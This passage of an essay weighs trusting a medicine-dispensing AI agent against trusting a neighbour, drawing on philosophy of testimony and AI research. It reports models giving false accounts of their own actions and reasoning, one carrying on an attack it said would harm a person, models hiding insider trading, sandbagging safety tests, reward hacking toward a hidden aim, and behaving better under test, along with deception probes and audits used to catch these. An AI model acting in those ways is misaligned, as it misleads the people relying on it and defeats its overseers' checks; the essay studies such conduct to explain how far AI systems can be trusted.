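A promise raises a further problem because it is about what the speaker will do. Suppose the neighbour gave up drinking in the evenings but has lapsed twice, and she now promises to stay sober for the two weeks. If she believes there is a good chance that she will fail, her promise looks insincere, but if she believes she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence.

Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that someone who promises to stay sober despite evidence that she may not need not be insincere or irrational. Whether she drinks is up to her, so she can settle the question by deciding, based on her reasons for staying sober, while an onlooker can only predict what she will do. In an interview with Marshall, in *evidence agency and bad faith*, he explains the difference with a marathon that allots its places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance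 of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running the race. She can only wait for the lottery result, but she can't treat running as a second lottery, because whether she runs is up to her. She should use the second figure to judge how hard it will be and how much to train.

Marušić draws a parallel conclusion about the person who receives the promise. To them, a promise is normally "an occasion for me to trust you" rather than data for predicting what the other person will do. In *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, he describes trust as a belief you hold as someone dealing with another person rather than studying them. He accepts that promises predict behaviour, and that you have to consider how trustworthy the promiser is.

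Critics think Marušić makes promising too easy. D'Cruz and Kalef, in *Promising to Try*, hold that people who see a significant chance of failure should usually promise only to try. Marušić thinks that "I promise to try to be faithful to you" sounds hollow, because only the speaker could cause the promise to fail. *The Promising Puzzle* treats promising against the evidence as always morally problematic, but argues that people often have good evidence that they will succeed where they or others have failed before.

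D'Cruz and Kalef seem to be right about the medicines. Marušić's view is most attractive when the person who accepts the promise also bears the risk, as in a marriage, but here your father bears it. A neighbour who said "I'll try, and here is my sister's number in case I can't" would have told you something more useful than one who swore she would never drink.

The agent's message that it will ring the pharmacist also looks like a promise, but Marušić's argument depends on the promiser being able to settle the matter by deciding. If the agent's training and instructions settle what it does, it is sensible, and not disrespectful, to predict its behaviour. The company could promise on the agent's behalf, but Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that this doesn't fully solve the problem. A promise creates a commitment from one party to another, and when a chatbot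 produces the words of a promise, you may have a claim that nobody has undertaken to meet. For example, the company may not know that its agent has offered to sit up with your father until midnight.

### Can a machine assert anything?

To assert something is to put it forward as true. Ants that happened to trace "the dose is 3 mg" in spilt sugar would have produced a sentence without asserting it. For an output to count as an assertion, Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that the speaker's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people the speaker deals with be able to impose sanctions on the speaker.

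A language model trained just to predict text fails the descriptive requirement, because its outputs need only be probable continuations. A model trained further to give correct answers, or answers that its sources support, may meet that requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the requirement about sanctions.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out what sanctioning requires on this account: people must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how credible chatbots are, and training on human ratings makes a model's behaviour sensitive to people's opinion of it. But nothing seems to be bad *for* the model. Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. The thermometer responds to its reputation,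 in a way, by cleaning and recalibrating itself after enough complaints, but you can't punish it.

Williams and Bayne think this makes assertion too all-or-nothing. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when you ask what she did today has a shaky grasp of the norms of assertion, and hardly suffers if people stop believing her. They call her a "proto-asserter", someone still on the way to asserting things. They give chatbots the same status for different reasons. Chatbots defend their statements, explain them, withdraw them when corrected, and distinguish telling a story from stating a fact. The philosopher Neri Marsili similarly holds that machine speech fits some accounts of assertion better than others.

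Butlin and Viebahn's reason for caring about sanctions matters more to you than whether the agent's message counts as an "assertion". The prospect of losing credibility makes human speakers careful, so without it you have one less reason to expect care. The message may still be reliable. The thermometer with the button recalibrates, so it might be more accurate than a neighbour who dreads being wrong but makes excuses.

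*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) proposes a separate category called *AI-testimony*. Freiman thinks the usual concept of testimony assumes a human speaker, because it requires one who intends to inform you and whom you can trust and hold to standards of rationality and responsibility. AI-testimony has none of these requirements. An output counts if it states or implies a proposition, an AI generated and delivered it with no human directly involved, and receiving it feels like hearing from a person. A recorded station announcement or your phone reading out a text from your brother doesn't count.

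The category is convenient, but it doesn't help you decide what to believe. On Freiman's definition, you gain knowledge by AI-testimony if those conditions hold and the proposition is true. Suppose the agent never found the clinic's letter, made up a dose, and happened to get it right. That would meet every condition, but you wouldn't know the dose. The definition also needs a reliability condition. Resemblance to a human speaker can't ensure reliability, since an unreliable system can sound as human as a reliable one.

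### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue for a more drastic conclusion, starting from the widely held view that machines can't bear moral responsibility. They explain this by saying that responsibility requires the possibility of remorse and punishment, and that we couldn't tell real remorse from fake in something with the body of a filing cabinet. But they say their argument works with any other explanation.

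They then borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, in which making a claim commits you to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab her favourite toy and leave, hasn't really made the claim. Since machines can't take on such commitments, Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for the machine.

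If your father's thermometer shows 39.4°C, you have an excellent reason to think he has a fever, even though the thermometer bears no responsibility for the reading. Sparrow and Flenady would say that you are really relying on the people who made and approved it, and often you are. But you could also use a thermometer whose maker you didn't know, if you had tested it in melting ice and in warm water beside one you knew to be accurate, and it read correctly each time. You would be responsible for your belief, but the reading is good evidence because it rises and falls with the temperature, not because you take responsibility. Similarly, a dog that barks whenever your father falls gives you a reason to ring the neighbour, even if nobody has vouched for the dog.

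Sparrow and Flenady concede most of this. They discuss Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things, and they allow that you can infer from the squawk that something red is there. They also allow that people can watch a machine over time and conclude that its outputs track something. But they deny that you can use the content of the squawk as a premise, as you could if a person had said it. Yet once you have inferred that something red is there, you can use *that* as a premise for whatever you like. So the machine's output has some worth as evidence. The remaining difference from a person's word is that there may be nobody who has to answer for the output if it is wrong.

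The comparison with instruments has a limit, however. A thermometer does one thing, so a few checks are good evidence about its next reading. A language model can produce a sentence about anything, and tests cover only a small fraction of what it can produce. Its success with printed letters may not carry over to handwritten ones.

Sparrow and Flenady also say that ChatGPT can tell you that red things are coloured but can't stop when a light turns red. That limit no longer applies to systems that can act. A medicine agent can report that a dose is wrong and then keep the dispenser locked. This meets part of Brandom's demand that speakers back up their words with action, though the agent still can't answer for its mistake if the dose was right.

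### Deciding whether to believe a chatbot

People regularly decide whether to believe sources they have no relationship with, such as an unfamiliar website. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus examines five ways of doing this and argues that each works badly for a chatbot. His examples come from the ChatGPT of 2023, so they show how these methods can fail but not how often they fail now.

You believe a medical encyclopedia on authority, because it is an established source. Magnus thinks a chatbot couldn't be an authority on anything, because it models what people write but not the world they write about. If you trained such a system on everything people have said about chess, it might play a decent game, but it might also make an illegal move or start telling an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

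This is the weakest part of his case. Williams and Bayne describe research by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers shifted that activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So these models represented something about truth and used it. Authority can also come from outside the model. An agent that quotes the clinic's letter and shows you the page is relying on the clinic's authority, and you can check the quotation.

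Somebody who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but Magnus rightly points out that fluency is a much weaker sign of knowledge in a chatbot.

**Plausibility.** You can reject a claim because it is absurd. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about something called the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. You don't need to know any philosophy to see that this is wrong. With chatbots, this test is only good for rejecting claims, but with people it can also give you a reason to accept them. If a sensible person seriously tells you something plausible, that may be enough, because they would have warned you if they were guessing. Magnus thinks a chatbot gives no such warning, and that its expressions of confidence are unrelated to how likely it is to be right. The evidence on that point is more mixed.

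Calibration means asking a source about things you already know and, if the answers are right, believing it about the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, because it would be a strange coincidence if her knowledge ended exactly where yours did. But ChatGPT gave Magnus good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and terrible ones about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a part of the same topic that appears in only a handful of papers. It said it had no information about the thesis when asked without any preparation, but wrote several paragraphs when asked after a conversation about inductive risk.

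With a chatbot, the coincidence may not be so strange. You probably know the parts of a subject that people write about most, and so does a system that learned from what people wrote. You may both lack knowledge of the same obscure parts. A rare interaction that the pharmacist once explained to you is therefore a better test of what the chatbot knows about your father's medicines than whether he can take the tablets with water.

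**Sampling** means asking several sources and believing what they agree on. Asking several chatbots helps less than it seems to, because their errors overlap. Magnus adds that there is little point in asking a chatbot if you are going to consult traditional sources anyway, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. If the agent tells you the new dose is in the third paragraph of Tuesday's letter, you can confirm it in ten seconds.

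### How well do people detect lies?

You probably couldn't tell if the neighbour were lying, any more than you could with the agent. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which a total of 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements as true and 47% of lies as lies.

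By these figures, the feeling that someone is honest is very weak evidence that they are. People get this feeling from 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so its likelihood ratio is only about 1.15. If you were 50% confident in the neighbour's message, hearing her say it and sounding honest should raise your confidence to about 53%.

Most of the judges in these experiments watched strangers briefly, and the liars often had little at stake, so you may do somewhat better with a neighbour you have known for thirty years. But people rarely catch lies by watching faces. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie. Most had learned of it afterwards, from other people, physical evidence or a confession.

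The neighbour's word is worth a lot for other reasons. Most people tell the truth about most things, particularly when they have nothing to hide, and your father's next blood test could reveal a lie about his tablets. Neither reason depends on your being able to tell from her face whether she is lying, so you can ask whether either also applies to the agent.

### What trustees report about themselves

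Messages often include statements about the sender, such as "I'm certain", "I've checked the letter" or "I gave him half because he'd been sick". You might expect the sender to be the best witness to these things.

In *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, Wallbank and Reisner imagine a woman who says she can taste how much of the ground coffee has dissolved in a cup. They think her saying so is no evidence that she can, and that you would need to compare her verdicts with measurements. "No evidence" is slightly too strong, since most people who lacked the skill would be afraid to claim it in front of someone with a measuring device. But a program instructed to present itself as an expert won't have that fear, so this reason for believing a person's claim doesn't apply to it.

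People are also bad at reporting their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

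The shoppers' explanations seem to have had no connection to the cause of their choice, so the shoppers would have said much the same whatever that cause was. They weren't lying, because a liar knows the truth and says something else. A report with no connection to the cause has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence about the cause even if it happens to be true.

Magnus recounts how two American lawyers submitted court papers in 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. It probably produced "I have double-checked" just because those words were likely to come next. Calling this a lie would suggest that it had a record of what it had done and hid it. *Chatbot apologies* describes an exchange from November 2024 in which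 a user asked the language model Llama why it couldn't provide links. Llama answered that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, it answered that its training data contained no web addresses.

You can test whether a report is connected to what it describes by changing the thing and seeing whether the report changes. Researchers at Anthropic have done this in several ways. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint had evidently changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

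Another team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). One set of internal pathways estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that it must end in 5. But when the team asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Apparently, the model had learned to give an explanation of addition that didn't match the method it had learned to use.

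Some self-reports do seem to be connected to what they describe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey artificially activated the pattern for a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever reported one when he had done nothing. If false alarms happened 1% of the time, "yes, I notice something about bread" would be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, while "no, nothing" would be very weak evidence that no concept had been activated. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to make risky choices without describing those choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as fond of risk.

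All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may report on themselves better. But a model can say something true and still not act on it. Claude Mythos 5, for example, said that its attack would harm a real person and carried on attacking.

Statements of confidence are easier to check, because you can count how often the speaker is right. Suppose two agents each read 100 letters and get ten wrong. One says it is certain about all of them. The other says it is certain about 80 and unsure about 20, and it gets one of the 80 wrong and nine of the 20. They are equally accurate, but with the second agent you could ring the clinic about the 20 doubtful letters and catch nine of the ten mistakes.

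Language models seem to have the information they would need to be like the second agent. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that before the model was trained to be an assistant, the probabilities it gave to its answers on a standard test closely matched how often they were right. The match was worse after that training. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues asked several models of the same period to state their confidence in words. The models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% and were right less often than that. So Magnus was wrong that a model's confidence can't have anything to do with the truth, but he had good reason not to rely on the confidence it states.

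The remedy for a false report depends on whether it was a lie or was never based on what happened. If the neighbour might lie about the tablet, you can make it easier for her to admit that she forgot, or remind her about the blood test. Neither will help with a program that writes "He's had his tablet" because that message usually follows ten o'clock. The program needs a connection to the dispenser, so that it sends the message only when a sensor records that the compartment has opened. Even then, your father may have dropped the tablet. But you can test the connection before you leave by unplugging the sensor one evening and seeing whether the agent still sends the message.

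## May trust go beyond the evidence?

Suppose one of your father's painkillers goes missing while you are away. The neighbour writes that it must have rolled under the fridge, and you believe her. If the software agent had sent the same message, you would probably have rung the company. That looks unfair to the agent, since the missing tablet seems to be the same evidence in both cases. But many philosophers think trusting a person involves giving her more credit than the evidence supports, and that this can be rational. If they are right, we need to know whether a machine could ever qualify for the same credit.

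### Resisting the evidence

Judith Baker (1987) and Karen Jones both observed that people resist evidence against those they trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "blinkered vision". For example, if you trust your brother not to harm anyone, you will resist any evidence that he has.

Some of this resistance comes from already having a lot of evidence. Suppose you are 99% confident that the neighbour isn't stealing painkillers, and that a missing tablet is three times as likely if she is. One missing tablet lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, so you should still be 97% confident in her, and the fridge is a good explanation. But it is a mistake to explain each missing tablet separately and return to 99% every time. If each loss is independent evidence, five of them should lower the odds to 99 to 243, or 29% confidence. A trusting person may never do this calculation,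 because no single tablet was enough to change their mind.

People who defend this kind of trust usually appeal to what it makes possible. Philosophers call such reasons *end-directed* and distinguish them from *truth-directed* reasons, which bear on whether the person will do what you trust them to do. A patient in an emergency room may do well to trust the doctors because it keeps her calm when she can't control anything. You may do well to trust your brother because you couldn't have a loving relationship with him otherwise. You will sleep better if you trust the neighbour, and asking her to count the tablets would hurt her feelings. These are good reasons not to ask, but they don't make it any more likely that the tablet is under the fridge.

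### Can usefulness be a reason to trust?

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that nobody can fully trust a person for end-directed reasons. She discusses the philosopher Richard Holton's example of a drama class exercise in which a student shuts her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. Holton thinks the student can decide to trust them without believing that they will catch her. Hieronymi replies that there are two possible cases. If the student concludes that they will catch her, she trusts them fully, and any fear she still has is irrational, like fear of the dark. If she remains in doubt and falls for an end-directed reason, such as that it would be good for the class, she has only *entrusted* herself to them, and her fear is reasonable.

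The difference matters more when trusting someone just means believing her. Suppose your friend's employer accuses her of a serious mistake, and she asks you to believe that she didn't make it. You can act as if she were innocent for the sake of the friendship, but you can't believe she is innocent for that reason. Hieronymi argues that this is because you come to believe something by settling whether it is true. If you are convinced that believing your friend would be good for the friendship, you have only settled whether it would be good to believe her.

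The person you trust may notice the difference too. In another of Hieronymi's cases, you arrange to meet a friend for dinner, then learn that all her other friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening. You doubt she will come, but you go anyway. When she arrives and you tell her this, your doubt bothers her more than your decision to go impresses her. Hieronymi concludes that the more you need the value of trusting to make up for your doubts, the less you trust.

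Someone could object that a person who puts something precious into doubtful hands trusts a great deal. Hieronymi accepts that, in one ordinary sense of the word, people trust more when they risk more, and she offers her own sense as a refinement of that one. Her point about belief seems right, and it doesn't depend on which sense you prefer.

Like Moran and Marušić, Hieronymi doesn't think that trusting a friend means treating her as an instrument or studying her. Hieronymi suggests that you assume your friend is trustworthy and expect her to act on her reasons, especially the reason that you are counting on her. In much the same way, you expect to be at tomorrow's lecture because the topic interests you, not because you have studied your own habits. Perhaps you are entitled by default to assume that your friend is trustworthy. Hieronymi calls this suggestion sketchy, but it might explain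 why trust resists evidence. It wouldn't excuse ignoring five missing tablets, though, because those count against the assumption.

### Trust that makes itself true

Therapeutic trust, an idea that H. J. N. Horsburgh introduced in 1960, can go against the evidence. Parents who leave their teenagers in charge of the house, hoping to make them more trustworthy, may believe that the teenagers could well abuse their trust. On Hieronymi's account, these parents entrust the house to their children without fully trusting them.

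Victoria McGeer thinks that trust of this kind is *more* substantial than trust that the evidence already supports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argues that the parents' hope can have a "galvanizing effect" on how the teenagers see themselves. If the teenagers are likely to respond well, the parents have a truth-directed reason to trust them, because trusting them makes it more likely that they will look after the house. McGeer and Philip Pettit, like Jones, think that being trustworthy involves being moved by the fact that someone is counting on you, which they call *trust-responsiveness*. Pettit had earlier described a less noble way it can work. People like others to think well of them, and trusting someone shows that you think well of them, so they will want to keep your good opinion.

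Suppose your teenage nephew offers to collect your father's prescription. From what you know of him, he follows through on such offers 55% of the time if nobody trusts him to, and 80% if somebody does. If he forgets, the pharmacy can deliver the tablets for a fee, so you would be content with a 70% chance that he'll remember.

| Your position | Chance that he collects the prescription |
|---|---|
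| You have decided not to trust him | 55% |
| You are undecided, with an even chance of trusting him | 67.5% |
| You will probably trust him (60%) | 70% |
| You trust him, and he knows it | 80% |

Before you decide whether to trust him, you have no right to be 80% confident that he will go. But you may already believe that he would be 80% likely to go if you trusted him, and that is enough to make trusting him reasonable. Once you have trusted him and he knows it, you may be 80% confident that he will go. Your evidence as a whole supports that confidence, even though the evidence of how he behaves when nobody trusts him does not.

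If you expect 55%, you won't trust your nephew, and 55% will be the right figure. If you expect 80%, you will trust him, and 80% will be right. Because either expectation makes itself accurate, the evidence doesn't force you to adopt one of them, and you can choose between them out of affection for him. Hieronymi could agree, since you give him the job out of affection, but your belief that he will do it then rests on evidence of how he responds.

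However, it matters what he responds to. If having the job is enough, you can give it to him while doubting him. If he responds only to real confidence and can tell when you are pretending, you would have to be confident first, which is hard when you are starting from 55%. McGeer answers that your nephew can respond to your hope, which is compatible with doubt. Hieronymi thinks that people who consider the doubt unreasonable may resent such trust as a "high-handed" attempt to build a relationship. Both reactions are plausible, and which is likelier depends on your nephew.

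People easily make two mistakes with figures like these. One is to count the effect of trust twice. If your 80% comes from days when people trusted him, it already includes that effect, so you can't add another 25 points for your own trust. The other is to assume that any improvement is enough. If trust raised his chances only from 55% to 65%, it would do him good but still leave you short of 70%. Parents can reasonably accept that shortfall, because they care about what their son will be like in five years and they are risking their own house. But it would be wrong to try to improve your nephew's character by putting him in charge of your father's blood thinner, because your father would bear the risk.

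### Does any non-human respond to being trusted?

McGeer and Pettit's argument works for your nephew because of the 25 points that trust adds. Most things people rely on don't become more reliable when trusted. Nguyen trusts his online calendar in the sense that he goes to whatever events it lists, but his trust doesn't make the entries more accurate. A dog may well behave better for a confident owner, though it probably doesn't understand that anyone is counting on it.

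Companies are a more promising case, because the people who work for them can understand this. Clark (2024), in a thesis on whether businesses can be trustworthy, connects trustworthiness to an obligation that arises when someone offers their reliability as a reason. A firm that advertises how safe your father will be with its agent seems to have taken on such an obligation. Mark Alfano, who has also written about trust as a self-fulfilling prophecy, holds in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* that people can have trusting relationships with institutions but probably not with artifacts. He describes trust as leading people to become trustworthy "or at least simulate" it. Simulated trustworthiness would be enough to get your father his tablets for as long as it lasted.

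Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, proposes building AI systems that respond to trust. He rejects giving robots faces that people find trustworthy, because this would increase people's trust without making the robots any better. Instead, he draws on Pettit's point about esteem. Some AI systems learn by trying to maximise a reward, a number that measures how well they are doing, and Chen would include people's good opinion of the system in that number. His example is a system that scores applicants for credit. Lenders, economists and government agencies would rate it, and the ratings of well-regarded raters would count for more. Alternatively, the system could work out what to value by observing a trustworthy human scorer.

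Nobody had built such a system when Chen wrote, and it is doubtful that one would be trust-responsive. Chen himself says that responding to trust requires awareness that someone is counting on you. He argues that a system connected to the world by sensors could have simple mental states about things like bank statements. But a system could have those states, and excellent ratings, without being aware that anyone depended on it.

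Chen also admits that the system might find ways to get a high reward without deserving it, but says this is a problem for AI research in general. It seems worse for his proposal than for most, because a good opinion, like the neighbour's reputation on the street, depends only on conduct that others find out about. His raters also don't include the applicants, who are the ones who suffer if the system wrongly turns them down.

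### What a trust game can show

Economists study trust with a two-player game. The first player, the trustor, gets $10 and decides how much of it to send to the second player, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. A meta-analysis of games between people found that trustees return about 37% of what they receive, or about $1.12 for every dollar the trustor sent.

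Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, used this game to study 20 language models. For their main measure, they asked each model to imagine it was an economist rather than a player, showed it what five trustees had returned, and had it predict what share another trustee would return. They then generated five new results from that prediction, showed the model those, and repeated the process 30 times. Because the model saw so little data each time, its predictions moved away from the starting figures and toward what it expected of trustees in general. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to how people behave, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that trustees would return less.

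The researchers also had GPT-4.1 play the trustee. Its estimates of what other trustees would return predicted its own returns slightly better than the human figures did, with a typical error of 0.119 rather than 0.127. The model seems to have returned roughly what it estimated other trustees would, as you might expect of a system trained on human writing.

That doesn't show that being trusted influenced it. Suppose you send a trustee $5, which becomes $15, and he gives you back $6. He may have done so because you counted on him, but he may also think it unfair to keep all the money, or be generous to everyone. You could compare him with trustees who received $15 because a computer sent it and the first player had no say. If they also return $6, your trust made no difference. If they return $4, your trust may have led him to return the extra $2.

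A further problem with a language model is that the money is imaginary and the model couldn't use it anyway, so returning some of the $15 is no sacrifice. Even if the model returned more when someone had chosen to trust it, it might be copying how people in its training data play. The result would still be useful, because McGeer and Pettit's truth-directed argument depends on trust raising the chance of good conduct, and trust could have that effect on a model that dependably copies people.

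The company could run a more relevant test on your father's agent. It could simulate a large number of homes, telling the agent in half of them that a nurse checks every dose and in the other half that the family is relying on the agent alone. If the agent made fewer mistakes when told the family was relying on it alone, that would be some evidence of trust-responsiveness, but also a reason to ask why it had been less careful when told a nurse was checking. An agent that gets 80% of difficult letters right whether or not anyone trusts it is better than one that needs trust to reach 80%.

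### How much evidence people demand

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) found that people were less willing to take a risk on a person than on a lottery with the same odds. You might expect the opposite if people generally gave one another credit beyond the evidence. Participants could take a certain $10 or a risk that would pay either $15 or $8. Chance decided the outcome in two versions, and in one of these the outcome also affected what a second person earned. In the third version, a trust game, the second person decided the outcome and would get $15 for repaying the trust or $22 for betraying it.

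Participants stated the minimum probability of getting the $15 that they would require to take the risk. They took it only if the real probability was at least that high, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

| Who decides the outcome | Average lowest acceptable chance of $15 |
|---|---|
| Chance, with nobody else affected | 37% |
| Chance, with another person's earnings affected | 32% |
| The other person | 54% |

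Someone who cared only about average winnings would have accepted a 29% chance of being repaid, which was also the share of trustees who repaid trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the higher demand in the trust game to *betrayal aversion*, meaning that being let down by someone hurts in addition to losing the money. If we treat the average participant as one person who values every dollar equally, the rise from 32% to 54% is what we would expect if betrayal felt like losing $3.50 on top of the $2 it actually cost.

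The experiment involved 145 people around Boston, about 30 of whom were trustors in the trust game. *Betrayal Aversion*, by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, later found the same general pattern across six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

*Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) compared human trustees with a machine that made each choice as often as people did. Participants trusted the human less than the machine, even after the researchers allowed for what participants expected others to do and how they felt about unknown odds. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger toward the human trustees. However, this machine was more like a loaded die than an agent that writes to you about your father every evening, and people might well feel betrayed by such an agent.

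These participants wanted better odds because failure would hurt more, so they weren't necessarily underestimating other people. End-directed reasons can properly have this effect, because what you stand to gain or lose affects how likely success must be before you rely on someone, though not how likely it is. If a machine can't betray you, you could reasonably accept slightly worse odds from the agent than from the neighbour. With a blood thinner the difference should be tiny, because an overdose would do your father the same harm in either case, and that matters far more than your feelings. The company would also have betrayed you if it had set up the agent to skip checks to save money.

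### Does the licence extend to machines?

When you accept the neighbour's story about the fridge without asking her to count the tablets, you are partly being a good friend. She could fairly complain if you demanded a count after one lost painkiller. Friendship can justify not asking for a count, but it doesn't justify believing more than the evidence supports. This reason for not checking doesn't apply to the software agent if, as Ryan holds, nothing matters to it, because you can then demand a count every night without wronging anyone. If an agent could mind your suspicion, checking might wrong it, but it would have to mind a great deal to outweigh your father's safety.

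The argument that trusting someone can make them more trustworthy is different, because nothing in it rules out machines. Your nephew might do better if you stopped checking on him, but so far nobody seems to have evidence that trusting a machine makes it behave better. At present, trusting it is more likely to make things worse. Suppose the agent gets 95% of difficult letters right whether or not you trust it, and you catch half of its mistakes by reading the letters yourself. Together you get 97.5% right. If you come to trust the agent enough to stop reading them, that falls to 95%.

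## Can testing, inspection and outside vouching replace knowledge of motives?

Before your flight, you could examine the software agent in ways no neighbour would put up with. You could give it the same letter from the clinic a hundred times and compare the answers. An engineer could record what happens inside it as it answers, and the company could look up how it trained the agent. None of this depends on the agent having goodwill or a conscience. If the tests are good enough, or if somebody reliable has already done them, you might not need to know anything about its motives.

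### Replaying the same evening

If you ask the neighbour twice, ten minutes apart, what she would do about a vomited tablet, she will remember the first time and wonder what was wrong with her answer. But a tester can return a program to exactly its earlier state, change one detail, and run the evening again many times to find out whether that detail matters.

If the company runs 50 old letters through the agent 20 times each, the results will show which letters it always misreads and which it misreads sometimes. Running a single letter 1,000 times would show much less. An agent that mistakes a handwritten 7 for a 1 may get one letter wrong every time and all the others right, so testing a wide range of letters matters more than doing many runs.

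Replays can also show what influences a decision, which is much of what people want to know when they ask about motives. Suppose the tester runs 500 evenings on which the company earns nothing from refills, then the same 500 with an added line saying that it earns £5 on each refill. If the agent orders an unnecessary refill on 20 evenings without the commission and on 60 with it, chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. You can't run this test on a pharmacist you suspect of the same thing, because she can't live through the same day twice, once with a commission and once without. The test doesn't show whether the agent *wants* the company to make money, but you don't need to know that to protect your father.

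Testers discover only the influences they think to vary, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than in your father's kitchen. Tests built from records of real use help somewhat with both problems. Before staff start using a new model in their ordinary work, OpenAI replays records of past work with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. But those records come from situations that earlier models got into, and a more capable model may get into others.

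### Looking inside

A language model chooses each word using long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, and researchers set the weights so that the total is high when the model is lying and low when it is being honest. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built such probes for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They set the weights using simple material, such as text that the model processed under instructions either to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

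The researchers set the alarm to go off wrongly on 1% of ordinary chat messages, and at that setting it caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The lower figure gives an alarm a likelihood ratio of 95 in favour of deception. By comparison, the feeling that a person is honest has a ratio of about 1.15.

Even so, most alarms would be false if lies were rare. If 100 of every 100,000 messages were lies, the probe would catch 95 of them but also flag 999 honest messages, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. A reviewer would have to read about 1,100 messages to find those 95 lies, which is still far better than reading all 100,000.

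Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues didn't think their probes were robust enough to serve as a defence. They had set up the deception themselves, so they knew which answers were deceptive. Nobody has a labelled collection of lies that a model told for hidden reasons of its own, and such lies might look different inside the model. A probe might also miss a falsehood that the model doesn't represent as false. Claude Mythos 5 described a real software maintainer as part of a simulation, and it isn't clear that a probe would have registered this as a lie. Nor would a lie detector catch the agent honestly misreading a dose, because the agent wouldn't be lying.

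Hidden aims are harder to find than single lies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim. They taught it about supposed flaws in the programs that grade AI answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data worked out the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model as a customer would, did not.

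That is encouraging for inspectors but less so for you, since you are in the fourth team's position. But all four teams studied the same doctored model, so the exercise doesn't show how often auditors would wrongly report a sinister aim in an innocent one. Without that figure, you can't tell how much weight to give an auditor's accusation. The models in both studies are also old now, and the same methods may not work equally well on current ones.

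The teams could search the training record, among other things. Nobody has a comparable record of everything that ever earned the neighbour praise. We can learn about a model's competence from its training record. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, imagine a medical assistant whose developers trained it on a Reddit forum where people without expertise discuss medicine. You could predict from the record alone that its advice would sound convincing and be unsafe. The record is less reliable evidence of motive, because it shows what the developers rewarded, and the model may have learned something broader, as the model with the hidden aim did.

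### Do you need to see inside?

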